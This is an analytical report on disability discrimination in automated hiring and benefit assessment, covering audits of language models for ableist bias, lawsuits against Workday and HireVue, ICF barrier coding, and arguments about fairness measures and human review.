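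Most disabled candidates finished in the time allowed, but 10% (14 people) ran out of time, compared with 5% (3 people) of other candidates. Some other trouble affected 15% (21 people) of disabled candidates and 5% (3 people) of the others. These numbers are small, so the difference in running out of time could easily be chance, and the other difference is borderline statistically significant. The survey covered any automated test, with or without AI, because applicants often can't tell which kind they are taking.

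The individual accounts are more informative than the percentages. A blind candidate taking an English-speaking test was sternly warned not to have other programs open, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. The employer would have seen what looked like an ordinary completed test. Another blind candidate used ChatGPT to describe the pictures in a reasoning test, but the descriptions kept changing. A third candidate had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face before the interview, but could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right, and needed a carer's help. Shock and Silverman did not ask whether candidates had received adjustments.

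Recorded interviews also remove the chance to make small adjustments, because candidates answer fixed questions within a strict time limit and nobody is there to rephrase them. Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, spoke to 19 disabled job seekers in the United States, nine of whom had taken an AI interview. One participant, who sometimes has severe brain fog, said it was "really important" to be able to ask for clarification. Another uses ordinary interviews to judge the employer, for example by noticing whether the interviewer offers the lift as well as the stairs. A few participants did like recording their answers at a convenient time in a familiar place.

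The researchers showed participants a marketing video from HireVue, a large vendor of such interviews, and explained how AI can turn facial expressions and vocal cues into scores, although HireVue had announced in January 2021 that it no longer analysed faces. The video and explanation probably influenced participants' answers. Those answers are good evidence of what applicants lose when no person is present, but they do not show that software gave any of them a lower score.

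Some applicants get adjustments from recruiters without disclosing a disability. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviewers, quotes a candidate who asks to spread long interviews over several days and describes this as a scheduling matter. A recruiter can agree without knowing the reason, but an automated system can only offer this option if someone has built it in.

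Some evidence suggests that built-in adjustments can work. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Kassir and colleagues (2023) of an interactive hiring assessment already in use, with data on 400,000 people. Kassir and colleagues compared candidates who used adjustments for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with candidates who did not, and found the assessment's methods for reducing disparities effective. The comparison cannot include anyone who needed an adjustment that the assessment did not offer, and it counts people who needed an adjustment but never asked for it among those who did not use one.

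### GPT-4 and the disability awards

Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington tested GPT-4 for prejudice. They took a computer science graduate student's CV and an advertisement for a student research job at a large software company. They then made six expanded versions of the CV, each adding a disability-related leadership award, scholarship, panel appearance and membership. GPT-4 ranked each expanded version against the original for the job ten times. The expanded version should always have come first, because it contained everything in the original and more.

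| Disability mentioned in the richer CV | Times it came first, GPT-4 | Times it came first, customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The customised version was GPT-4 with written instructions to avoid ableism and apply principles of inclusion and disability justice. It did much better overall but no better for depression.

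GPT-4's explanations sometimes contradicted the CVs. It described the CV that mentioned autism as showing less leadership, although that CV listed an extra leadership award. It also tended to treat disability awards as diversity work and then describe the candidate's research as narrower than it was.

When Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 two identical CVs, it put one of them first in three of ten trials, so some of the results are noise. But noise alone would put the richer CV first about half the time, and GPT-4 did so only a quarter of the time. Further tests showed that GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability. The main weakness is that all 60 comparisons used one person's CV and one job, so they are repeated measurements of a single case. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the experiment is mostly of historical interest.

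### Audits of newer language models

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, ran a simpler test on a much larger scale. In each trial, a language model chose among three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One candidate disclosed a current or past disability, one said they had never had one, and one declined to answer. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2, made about 102,000 choices across 16 occupations. All five most often chose the candidate who said they had never had a disability.

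Llama and Mistral more often chose candidates who declined to say whether they had a disability than candidates who disclosed one, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. One explanation generated by Mistral included praise for the candidate without a disability for having "built a career without needing accommodations". This counted a possible need for adjustments against the other candidates, so the prejudice was partly about barriers.

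The design shows the direction of the bias but not how much it matters in practice. The models had to pick someone, and the candidates differed only in their answer to the disability question, so even a very slight preference could decide every trial. An employer can avoid this problem by keeping those answers from the software that ranks candidates, but that would not help an applicant whose CV mentions a disability award.

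*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined what models write about candidates rather than whom they choose. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a teaching or software job. Most candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and the researchers also varied gender, nationality and caste. They looked for eight kinds of harmful talk, such as doubting a candidate's competence or calling them inspiring because of their disability. At least one kind appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, and the rate of harm was up to 58 times the rate for a candidate with no stated identity.

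That ratio is hard to interpret. Managers have little occasion to patronise a disabled candidate when nobody has mentioned a disability, so the baseline was bound to be low. One of the eight harms, "technoableism", means presenting technology as a way to fix or overcome disability. The researchers' example is a line from GPT-4.1, "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else". A real manager who said this might be patronising the candidate, or might be about to order a screen reader. The audit can't distinguish between the two because its managers are fictional.

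An audit's set-up can affect its results as much as the candidate's identity does. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of models used for hiring, lending and medical triage. In that audit, ties and a preference for options in a certain position had effects about as large as the demographic effects it was meant to measure. An audit can also miss most of a bias if it checks only one kind of output. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) studied gender and race, not disability, using twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs. All five models it tested gave higher average salary estimates to the male versions, but their job recommendations tilted only slightly towards management for men.

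The customised GPT-4's improvement may not carry over to real recruitment either. Keita and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions against bias failed once the prompt contained realistic context, although the resulting bias favoured Black and female candidates. No instruction to a CV ranker would give Maya descriptions of the pictures in her test. None of these audits checks whether a person who needs an adjustment gets it.

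### Human recruiters discriminate too

A biased system could still discriminate less than the people it replaces. Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Lippens and colleagues (2023) of nearly all the experiments published between 2005 and 2020 in which researchers sent employers matched applications. It found that discrimination against disabled candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. The field experiment that Trewin cites also found that employers discriminated.

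These results can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 15 out of 60. The field experiments measured how often employers replied to an application, while GPT-4 compared two nearly identical CVs. To find out whether recruiters or software discriminate more, researchers would have to give both the same applications.

Combining human and automated judgment may not reduce bias much. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with advice from simulated language models and tended to follow the models' biases. The simulated biases concerned race, so this is only indirect evidence about disability.

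Software can also make rejections less independent. Suppose each of ten employers has a 50% chance of screening out an applicant who stammers. If their recruiters decide separately, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same scoring model with the same settings, they all reach the same decision, and the chance is 50%. How far this happens in practice depends on whether employers use the same features and settings, which is a disputed point in the largest American lawsuit about hiring software.

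### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). His complaint is about how the software sorted applications, not a refused adjustment.

Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, has let much of the case against Workday continue. In July 2024 she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in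 AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) lists disability discrimination among the allegations. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" at a hearing (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). These rulings decided which claims could proceed, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

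The applicants now want to sue on behalf of nationwide classes, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's court filings, gives its main arguments:

- Workday is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.
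- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that the features scored or ranked them at all.
- Applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

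The last argument is weaker than it sounds. If 95% of applications fail without a feature and 97% fail with it, the success rate falls from 5% to 3%, but most applicants in both groups will still describe rejection or silence. Detecting the difference would require records of every applicant's result and group. Workday says the data disclosed in the case do not include applicants' ages. Disability would probably be even harder to establish, because many applicants never disclose it.

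Applicants also have trouble finding out what a system measures. An autistic Reddit user quoted in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* believed that a Workday screening had assessed their eye contact and facial expressions. But two of the three features disputed in the lawsuit compare CVs or applications with job requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Judge Lin will hear arguments on the group claims on 9 March 2027.

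### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A complaint from March 2025 is more directly about a barrier. The American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed it against the software company Intuit and HireVue, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. They filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

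According to the complaint, an Intuit employee seeking a promotion had to take a HireVue video interview and asked for captions written by a person, because automatic captions make too many errors. She alleges that Intuit refused, that she did not get the promotion, and that the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". The complaint also alleges that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and people with certain accents or dialects.

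Both companies denied the allegations. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said the complaint was based on the mistaken assumption that Intuit had used an AI-based assessment in this interview.

HireVue's reply that its software did not score her answers would, if true, largely answer the allegation about speech recognition. It matters much less for the allegation about captions, because a deaf applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether a computer or a manager marks the answers. To assess that allegation, investigators would have to establish what she asked for, what Intuit offered and whether she could follow the interview.

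### The withdrawn American guidance

The EEOC had published guidance on disability and hiring software in May 2022, alongside a shorter document from the Justice Department. It described three ways in which an employer could break the Americans with Disabilities Act:

- failing to provide an accommodation that an applicant needs for a fair assessment
- using a tool that screens out a disabled person who could do the job with an accommodation
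- using a tool that makes unlawful medical enquiries

The guidance also warned employers about vendors who call their tools free of bias. A vendor may have compared results by race or sex, but a similar comparison would not be enough for disability, because the overall results can look fair even when the tool excludes one disabled person.

The EEOC removed the document from its website in January 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI. Employers' legal duties did not change, because the guidance had only explained the Act. As Shock and Silverman point out, employers still may not use tests that screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related, and most must still provide reasonable accommodations to applicants. But an applicant like Maya can no longer point a recruiter to current EEOC guidance on how those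 duties apply to a timed online game.

In *Disability, fairness, and algorithmic bias in AI recruitment*, Tilmes (2022) argues that when vendors try to turn fairness into something they can measure and optimise, they obscure the differences among disabled people and discard the context in which an impairment matters. Tilmes also argues that fairness methods can reduce some disparities but cannot make recruitment accessible on their own. The experiments on language models fit this fairly well. Counting rankings was a good way to detect prejudice against a disability award, and new instructions reduced it. But the blind candidate who closed their screen reader needed a change to the test's security rules.

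### Which harms researchers have studied

Hiring is one part of a wider literature on how algorithms affect disabled people. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, reviewed 76 publications, nearly all from computing research, and identified 175 instances of harm, which they grouped into 48 themes. Some instances came from real systems, and others from research prototypes or theoretical scenarios. The themes fall into five categories:

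| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Representational | A chatbot portrays disabled people as helpless |
| Allocative | A hiring system marks down behaviour that differs from its idea of a good employee |
| Quality of service | Face recognition works only when a wheelchair user gets out of the chair |
| Interpersonal | A social network infers someone's brain injury and suggests support groups |
| Societal | A diagnostic system reinforces the medical model of disability |

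Wang and colleagues caution that these numbers don't measure how often each harm occurs. They searched for work published between 2019 and 2023, before most audits of language models in hiring, and favoured publications about people's direct experience of technology. About a third of the papers were about blind and partially sighted people, which reflects researchers' interests more than the number of people affected.

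Interpersonal harm was the largest category, with 61 instances. Allocative harm, which includes losing a job or a benefit because of an algorithm, accounted for only 10%. One likely reason is that people notice when a camera fails to recognise them, but an applicant seldom learns that software ranked them fortieth instead of tenth.

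## Can a system record barriers instead of conditions?

A developer who wants to record barriers first needs a format for them. Doctors have long had standard codes for diagnoses, but far fewer people have tried to create codes for barriers such as a flight of stairs or an employer's attitude. The best-known attempt adds scores for a person's surroundings to their file. Other approaches measure what the person can do, let people choose their own adjustments, or inspect the building or web form without recording anything about the person.

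### Scoring stairs and lifts

The ICF, the World Health Organization's classification of functioning, includes codes for "environmental factors". WHO's overview *The ICF* (2024) groups them into products and technology, natural and built surroundings, support and relationships, attitudes, and services and policies. An assessor scores each factor by its effect on one person, from .0 to .4 if it is a barrier and from +0 to +4 if it helps, in which case it is called a facilitator.

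The assessor also scores the person's difficulty with each activity, from 0 (none) to 4 (complete), in two settings. "Capacity" is what the person can do in a standard setting, often a clinic, and "performance" is what they do in their usual surroundings. WHO recommends using the gap between the two as a guide to what could be changed in the person's surroundings.

Take the wheelchair user from the start of this report, whose employer has one step-free office and one where her desk is up a flight of stairs. The code d4601 covers moving around inside buildings other than the home, and e150 covers the design of buildings for public use, including workplaces. An assessor might score her like this:

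| What the assessor scores | Step-free office | Office with stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: getting around at work | 0 | 3 |
| Capacity without assistance: in a clinic, without her wheelchair | 4 | 4 |
| Capacity with assistance: in a clinic, in her wheelchair | 0 | 0 |
| Building design | +3 | .3 |
| Full coding | d4601.040, e150+3 | d4601.340, e150.3 |

Unlike her diagnosis, this record changes when she changes offices. But the gap is informative only if the assessor compares her performance with her capacity in the wheelchair. In the office with stairs, her performance (3) is three points worse than that capacity (0), probably because of the stairs. Her performance is slightly better than her capacity without assistance (4), which makes her surroundings seem mildly helpful, because that comparison combines the wheelchair, which helps her a great deal, with the stairs, which keep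 her from getting in. Scoring capacity with assistance is optional, and an agency that skipped it to save time would have only the misleading gap.

The codes are also coarse. A "severe" problem is anything from 50% to 95%, so an improvement from 90% to 55% would leave the score unchanged. The code e150.3 records a severe barrier in the building's design, but not whether the barrier is stairs or a heavy door. Longer codes add some detail, but someone still has to record separately which door is the problem.

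Assessors must also decide when the absence of something counts as a barrier, such as whether the lack of a bus is a barrier for a resident who can't drive in a village that has never had one. The same service can also both help and hinder, as when special transport for disabled people gets them to work but its limited hours stop them from staying late.

WHO explains that the ICF provides a profile of someone's functioning but doesn't classify them as disabled or not disabled, because the threshold depends on the purpose. A benefits agency would therefore need its own rule for converting the scores into payment amounts.

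### The Italian trial

Italy has tried this kind of coding on people applying for disability assessments. Francescutti, Gongolo and colleagues (2011), in *Description of the person-environment interaction*, report on 1,051 applicants from eight regions. Assessors scored each applicant's performance and capacity on a fixed list of activities and recorded the barriers and facilitators that affected each one. The researchers then used a decision tree to sort the results into six classes.

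| Class | Situation in one activity | Question for services |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious difficulty, with no facilitators or specific barriers recorded | What support would help? |
| B | Serious difficulty, with barriers | How can someone remove them? |
| C | Serious difficulty despite some support, sometimes with barriers too | How should the support change? |
| D | Little difficulty in either setting | Does this stay true over time? |
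| E | Little difficulty, with support that may exceed what the person needs | Could the person be more independent, or does the support need monitoring? |
| F | Little difficulty, because support makes up for a limitation | Can the support last? |

The tree sorts activities rather than people, so a man might be in class F for washing, because his sister helps him, and class B for getting to work, because his station has no lift. This is closer to the social model than any of the scoring systems described so far. Class F also prompts officials to ask whether the sister can keep helping, whereas a budget formula might just deduct her hours.

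Surroundings made more difference in some areas of life than in others. In learning and applying knowledge, 657 applicants had at least one moderate or worse difficulty in capacity, but only 472 had one in performance. In mobility, the number fell from 775 to 697. These are net figures, so they could fail to show applicants whose surroundings made things worse.

The assessors recorded nearly 50,000 facilitators, or about 47 per applicant, which suggests teams can collect this information on a large scale. The researchers aimed to describe people's situations and did not test whether recording a barrier led anyone to remove it.

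### Do assessors and software agree on the codes?

A barrier score is of little use if it depends on who fills in the form. Okochi, Utsunomiya and Takahashi (2005), in *Health measurement using the ICF*, had pairs of care professionals in Japan separately assess 742 older people within a week. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 if two assessors agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement averaged 0.46 for body functions and 0.55 for activities and participation, both conventionally considered moderate. Pairs in which both assessors had at least eight years' experience agreed more, and agreement was lower for people living at home than for those in institutions.

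Okochi and colleagues left out the environmental codes, partly because the others were easier to measure. Agreement on those easier codes was moderate, so agreement on the environmental codes may be lower.

Clear instructions help raters agree. *Supporting the clinical use of the ICF in Japan* reports a weighted kappa above 0.60 when raters had a reference guide, and above 0.70 for familiar activities such as walking and using the toilet. *The reliability and validity of rehabilitation set of the international classification*, a study of Chinese cancer patients, found high agreement between two raters on most categories in a sample of 121, but lower agreement on intimate relationships and basic social interactions. Both studies used short code lists with no environmental factors, so they are mainly evidence about scoring people. Their results are encouraging for tools based on the ICF, such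 as Australia's I-CAN interview, but not for barrier scores in particular.

Standard questionnaires about people's surroundings are also scarce. In *Brazilian version of the instrument of environmental assessment Craig Hospital Inventory*, Furtado, Sampaio and colleagues (2014) cite this shortage as a reason for translating one into Portuguese.

Software can assign some ICF codes. *Automated Coding of Under-Studied Medical Concept Domains* (2020) describes a system that links passages about mobility in medical notes to these codes. Its developers needed only a small set of labelled examples, expert definitions of the codes and a collection of similar text. But the codes were for activities such as walking, and a note like "walks 50 metres with a stick" can support one without any information about the pavement.

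*Artificial intelligence–enhanced mapping of the international classification of functioning, disability and health* compared the scores that clinicians and an AI system gave to 185 patients in 22 areas. The scores differed significantly in only three areas. One was the role of immediate family, an environmental factor, where the difference was small (1.22 against 1.18). But similar scores for a whole group can hide disagreement about individuals. If clinicians score one patient 0 and another 3, and the software does the reverse, both average 1.5 even though the software is off by three points on each patient. An agency that decides individual claims would need to compare the scores patient by patient.

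### Lundgard on what people are able to do

An agency that scores barriers must still decide what it owes the people who face them. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, approaches this question through a long dispute in political philosophy. John Rawls and his followers judge whether a society is just by how it distributes resources, which for Rawls include rights and opportunities as well as money. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look instead at capabilities, people's real opportunities to be and do things they value. For example, a train ticket is a resource, but it does not give a wheelchair user the capability to travel if the station has no ramp.

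Lundgard argues that the usual fairness measures in machine learning resemble measures of resources, because they compare groups by a single number, such as accuracy, that is only a means to what people want. Lundgard imagines a recruitment platform that sends skills tests to promising candidates, with a fairness rule that directs more tests to disabled people and other protected groups. The rule corrects an inequality in the number of tests sent, but a blind candidate whose screen reader doesn't work with the test gains nothing from receiving it.

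Counting completed tests instead could mislead in the same way. Lundgard argues that any single count can, because designers make each product with a particular kind of user in mind. The blind candidate who hired a friend to click the buttons, for example, would have counted as completing the test. The recruitment example is hypothetical, so it shows how a measure can mislead but not how often this happens.

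Single numbers do have an important advantage, which philosophers call publicity: outsiders can check them and compare people by them. Defenders of resource measures say that a measure sensitive to everyone's circumstances can't offer this, because it needs too much private information and makes comparisons murky. Lundgard answers that some loss of precision is acceptable if people's capabilities improve, and that an open, democratic process can make a measure public in another way. The process, adapted from work by Murphy and Gardoni, has five steps:

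1. Together with the people the system affects, choose the capabilities that matter.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, which may be numbers, ratings or written testimony.
3. Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, unless it is better to leave it in words.
4. Combine the results, for example by averaging them.
5. Redesign and re-evaluate the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, then raise the minimum.

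For the recruitment platform, Lundgard suggests indicators such as whether a candidate submits the test without reporting difficulties, and whether they can contact a person. Suppose the participants also measure whether a candidate can get the test in another format. One candidate scores 0.7 on all three indicators. Another scores 0.1 on completing the test and 1.0 on the other two. Both average 0.7, although the second can hardly use the test. Averaging in step 4 can therefore bring back the problem Lundgard set out to solve. Setting a separate minimum for each capability would avoid this.

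Lundgard answers four objections:

- Powerful institutions may control the process or turn it into a performance of consultation. Lundgard replies that developers can add theories of power to the framework where needed. This is a weak answer, because it does not say who could stop a company from ignoring the participants.
- The process is expensive. Lundgard accepts that this may matter for small projects, but says that the AI industry has plenty of money and has not shown that its systems benefit society.
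- Governments could compensate disabled people with extra resources, so resource measures can cope. Lundgard leaves open whether Rawls's full theory would do better than the fragments used in machine learning, but also argues that compensation may not get people past barriers and can be demeaning. An extra £2,000 a year won't put a lift in a station.
- Fairness measures may not really resemble resources. Lundgard maintains that they are closer to resources than to the alternatives, while allowing that they may be something new.

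The approach is more useful for choosing what to measure than as a ready-made score. It also needs information from other sources, because knowing that someone can't travel to work does not show whether the cause is the bus, the pavement or the timetable.

### Overrides, alternatives and personal settings

Some barriers disappear if people can avoid the automated system or adjust it. Trewin and colleagues recommend a manual override for people whose data look so unusual that a model is unreliable for them. They also say people should be able to inspect and correct the data behind a decision, and to opt out of having AI interpret their speech or behaviour. A telephone help system, for instance, could accept typed text as well as speech.

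A separate route can reveal that its users are disabled. If an employer offers a written interview only to applicants who disclose a disability, choosing it reveals that the applicant is disabled. Suppose instead that anyone may choose it, and that 100 of the 1,000 applicants are disabled. If 60% of the disabled applicants and 40% of the others choose it, 60 of the 420 people in the written group are disabled. That is 14%, compared with 10% of all applicants, so the choice reveals very little about whether someone is disabled.

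Trewin and colleagues think it may be acceptable for software to detect a stammer and send the recording to a speech recogniser that works better for people who stammer, but using the same detector to evaluate a job applicant could be discriminatory and illegal. They suggest making such inferences visible to the person, optional and open to challenge.

Wald (2021), in *AI Data-Driven Personalisation and Disability Inclusion*, contrasts classification, which puts people into groups, with personalisation, which adapts something to one person. Because disabled people differ so much, Wald thinks classification will work poorly for them and designers should start from unusual cases. But personalising by hand is laborious, since by Wald's calculation an iPhone has as many combinations of accessibility settings as the universe has atoms.

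Software can reduce the number of comparisons a user makes to find their preferred settings. To choose among five speaking rates for a screen reader, a user could compare all ten possible pairs. In Wald's method, the software first plays the slowest and fastest rates, then chooses each new pair based on the user's last answer, so three comparisons are enough. Twenty settings with five levels each have 5^20 combinations, about 95 trillion, but a user could adjust them one at a time in at most 60 comparisons if the best level for each setting doesn't depend on the others.

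At present, people have to repeat this work on each manufacturer's devices. Wald wants portable profiles that would apply someone's settings anywhere. Trewin and colleagues describe an international standard called AccessForAll, which gives people a machine-readable way to state what they need and gives services a way to state what they offer. Software can then compare the two. In the simplest version:

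barriers = needs − provisions

If a woman needs a step-free route and captions, and an office provides only captions, the system reports one barrier, the missing route. Once the office installs a lift and updates its entry, the barrier disappears without any change to her profile. The software never needs her diagnosis. This comes close to what the social model requires, as long as her profile and the office's entry are accurate and she can express her needs by ticking items on a list. A need such as "an easier day when my fatigue is bad" is much harder to match than captions.

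Wald points out that a profile can still reveal an impairment, for example by showing that someone uses a screen reader.

Personal settings also work best when the choice has little effect on other people. A phone company has no reason to doubt a user who asks for larger type, but a benefits agency can't let claimants choose their own budgets. The agency requires some evidence of what they need, and the most detailed evidence is often their own written accounts.

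### Language models that read personal accounts

All the methods so far require someone to turn a situation into a code, an index or an item on a list, but a language model can start from an ordinary account. Suppose a claimant writes, "I can reach the bus stop, but two drivers out of three won't lower the ramp, so I leave an hour early and I'm exhausted before work." A model could identify the transport problem, the drivers' behaviour, the lost hour and the fatigue, even though no form has a box for the drivers' behaviour.

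That largely removes the limit that fixed fields place on input. A developer no longer has to predict each barrier or collect thousands of labelled examples of it. The Royal Society's *Disability technology report* recommends methods that learn from a few examples, because data about disability are often sparse and come in many formats. It also recommends collecting data on specific functional challenges instead of disability identity. A model could do this from free text without asking whether the writer is disabled.

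Language models are now good at related tasks. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese. For each phrase, a search engine suggested codes from a primary care classification, and the model chose one. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, 28 models scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.85. The best included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger. But classifying a short phrase that has a known code is easier than classifying a page about someone's life.

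*The Patients' Voice in Clostridioides difficile Infection* is closer to that harder task, although it concerns a bowel infection rather than disability. It had two language models, Claude and DeepSeek, identify themes in patients' testimonials. The researchers first adjusted the models' instructions using 60 invented testimonials. Adding clearer thresholds for three similar themes raised Claude's average F1 score from 0.717 to 0.792 and DeepSeek's from 0.847 to 0.855. The wording of the instructions can therefore affect which themes a model finds, as a rating guide affects human assessors.

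Two doctors then coded 16 testimonials without seeing the models' answers and disagreed substantially. After a discussion, each recoded seven of them, and the lead researcher settled the 28 remaining disagreements, an average of four per testimonial. A high accuracy score means less when experts dispute the right answer, because the score partly measures agreement with whoever settled the dispute.

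Consistency is separate from accuracy. The researchers set both models to vary their answers as little as possible. If an agency did the same, the model might give the same answer every time it processed the same letter. But it could still give different answers for two letters that describe the same barrier in different words. One claimant might write "the premises lack step-free access" and another "I can't get in the place". To test for this, an agency would have to rewrite the same account in several styles and compare the results.

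Prejudice is another risk. Hiring experiments by Kamruzzaman and Kim and by Phutane and colleagues found bias in how models choose and describe people. The experiments didn't test how models find barriers in a text, but the bias is a good reason not to let a model make a decision about someone directly from their account.

Finding evidence and deciding what follows from it require different safeguards. If a model finds a mention of a broken lift in a claimant's letter, an assessor can check the letter. But the assessor can't use the letter to confirm a recommendation of six hours of support a week, because that number depends on the scheme's rules, its budget and what officials owe people in the claimant's situation. Newman-Griffis and colleagues made a similar distinction in their imagined benefits tool.

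Budget rules can also bring back the old limit after the model has read the account. If the rules have no category for hostile bus drivers, an agency may have an accurate summary of the problem and still pay the same amount. The model also cannot identify barriers that nobody wrote down. Some people leave out barriers they have lived with for so long that they no longer notice them, and others are too tired to write much.

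### Inspecting the test instead of the applicant

Many barriers affect everyone who has a particular need, so an organisation can look for them before any individual reports them. An audit of an employer's online test might produce a record like this:

| Feature | Finding | People likely to meet a barrier | Remedy | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Next" button | Has no label for screen readers | Screen reader users | Add a label | Test vendor |
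| Time score | Includes time spent finding the button | Screen reader users, people who type slowly | Remove time from the score | Employer and vendor |
| Spoken questions | Have no captions | Many deaf people | Add accurate captions | Test vendor |
| Help desk | Answers only by telephone | Many deaf people, people with speech impairments | Add email and live chat | Employer |

The record contains no diagnoses or personal data, and each finding comes with a remedy, unlike most scores about a person. It could also supply the list of provisions that AccessForAll needs. This approach suits UK service providers, whose duty to make adjustments starts before any particular disabled person arrives.

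Software can carry out part of an audit. It can check whether the buttons on a web page have labels, for example, and published accessibility guidelines list many such checks. But a page can pass them and still be unfair. Lundgard notes that screen reader users may navigate a page more slowly than other people but read text significantly faster, so a timed test could distort their scores in either direction. Only people who use screen readers can show what happens during the whole test.

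The prepared test cases that Trewin and colleagues recommend can help reveal unfair scoring. A tester might run the same applicant's answers through the system twice, once with long pauses and once without. If the pauses are irrelevant to the job, the score should stay the same. Trewin and colleagues also advise repeating the tests after each change, because a system can get better for most people while getting worse for a few.

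Inspectors auditing a workplace can measure a doorway, but they can't easily measure how colleagues will treat someone who asks for help with the door. They may miss a barrier that affects people with a rare combination of impairments, or approve a feature that helps one group and hinders another. Their records also go out of date, for example, when a lift breaks down.

An audit also can't determine how much support a particular person should receive. If a city makes every station step-free, a man with severe fatigue may still need a taxi, and somebody has to judge his claim individually.

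### Binns on human judgement

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns makes a philosophical case for involving people, based on what he calls individual justice. This is the idea that somebody should assess each case on its own merits, without inferring the answer from how other cases turned out. A classifier can't do this, however accurate it is, because it applies patterns learned from other people. A human reviewer can notice a fact that no designer expected and decide that it matters. In Arkansas, a reviewer could have understood that an amputee listed as having "no foot problems" was missing a foot.

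Binns also acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency. Two reviewers who carefully consider the same case may reach different conclusions, and the studies of ICF codes and patient testimonials suggest that this happens often. People do not always treat unusual cases kindly either, as Susan Archibald's unsuccessful interviews with Fife Council suggest.

A reviewer may also accept the computer's recommendation, as people tended to do in the University of Washington's hiring experiment and as some Australian disability officials reportedly do. Whether review helps depends on how many errors reviewers correct and how many they add. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong because its data leave out a barrier. Reviewers correct 30 of those errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 18 errors and leaves a total of 88. If talking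 to claimants let reviewers correct 70 errors instead of 30, the total would fall to 48.

A reviewer who reads only the record that the software used will rarely discover that it omits a flight of stairs. The reviewer needs a way to learn new facts, enough time to do so and the authority to change the result. Having reviewers write down their own view before they see the score would probably also help, because the score couldn't influence that view.

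Lundgard's more modest argument for human decision-makers is that people can question them. An applicant can explain to a recruiter why a test didn't work and ask what would happen if they took it another way. The recruiter may still be wrong, but the applicant has a chance to change the recruiter's mind. A form that accepts only a fixed set of reasons for a complaint doesn't give the applicant this chance, even if a person reads it.

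### What richer records cost

Recording more about someone's surroundings also reveals more about their private life. An agency that records barriers at home may learn who lives there, who helps with washing and how often the person goes out. These details could later support a fraud investigation or a cut in paid care. A policy of recording "context" could also give organisations a new excuse to ask the irrelevant questions that Duell-Piening warned about in Verfassungsblog.

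Claimants may also have to supply more evidence. Someone who once needed a doctor's letter might now need photographs of the stairs, a diary of missed buses and a statement from their sister. Language models make long accounts quicker to process, so agencies might ask for more of them. If two claimants face the same twelve barriers, one might describe all twelve with an advocate's help, while the other describes only two before she is too tired to continue. An agency that counts barriers would favour the first claimant because she had help with the form.

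Recording barriers also makes cases harder to compare. Officials can easily check whether two people with the same diagnosis received the same amount. It is much harder to judge whether someone with an unreliable lift and a supportive family needs more or less help than someone with a good lift and no family. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help people challenge their own results, but it wouldn't give officials a common scale for comparing cases. This difficulty is the strongest argument for keeping some simple measures, even if they miss a good deal.

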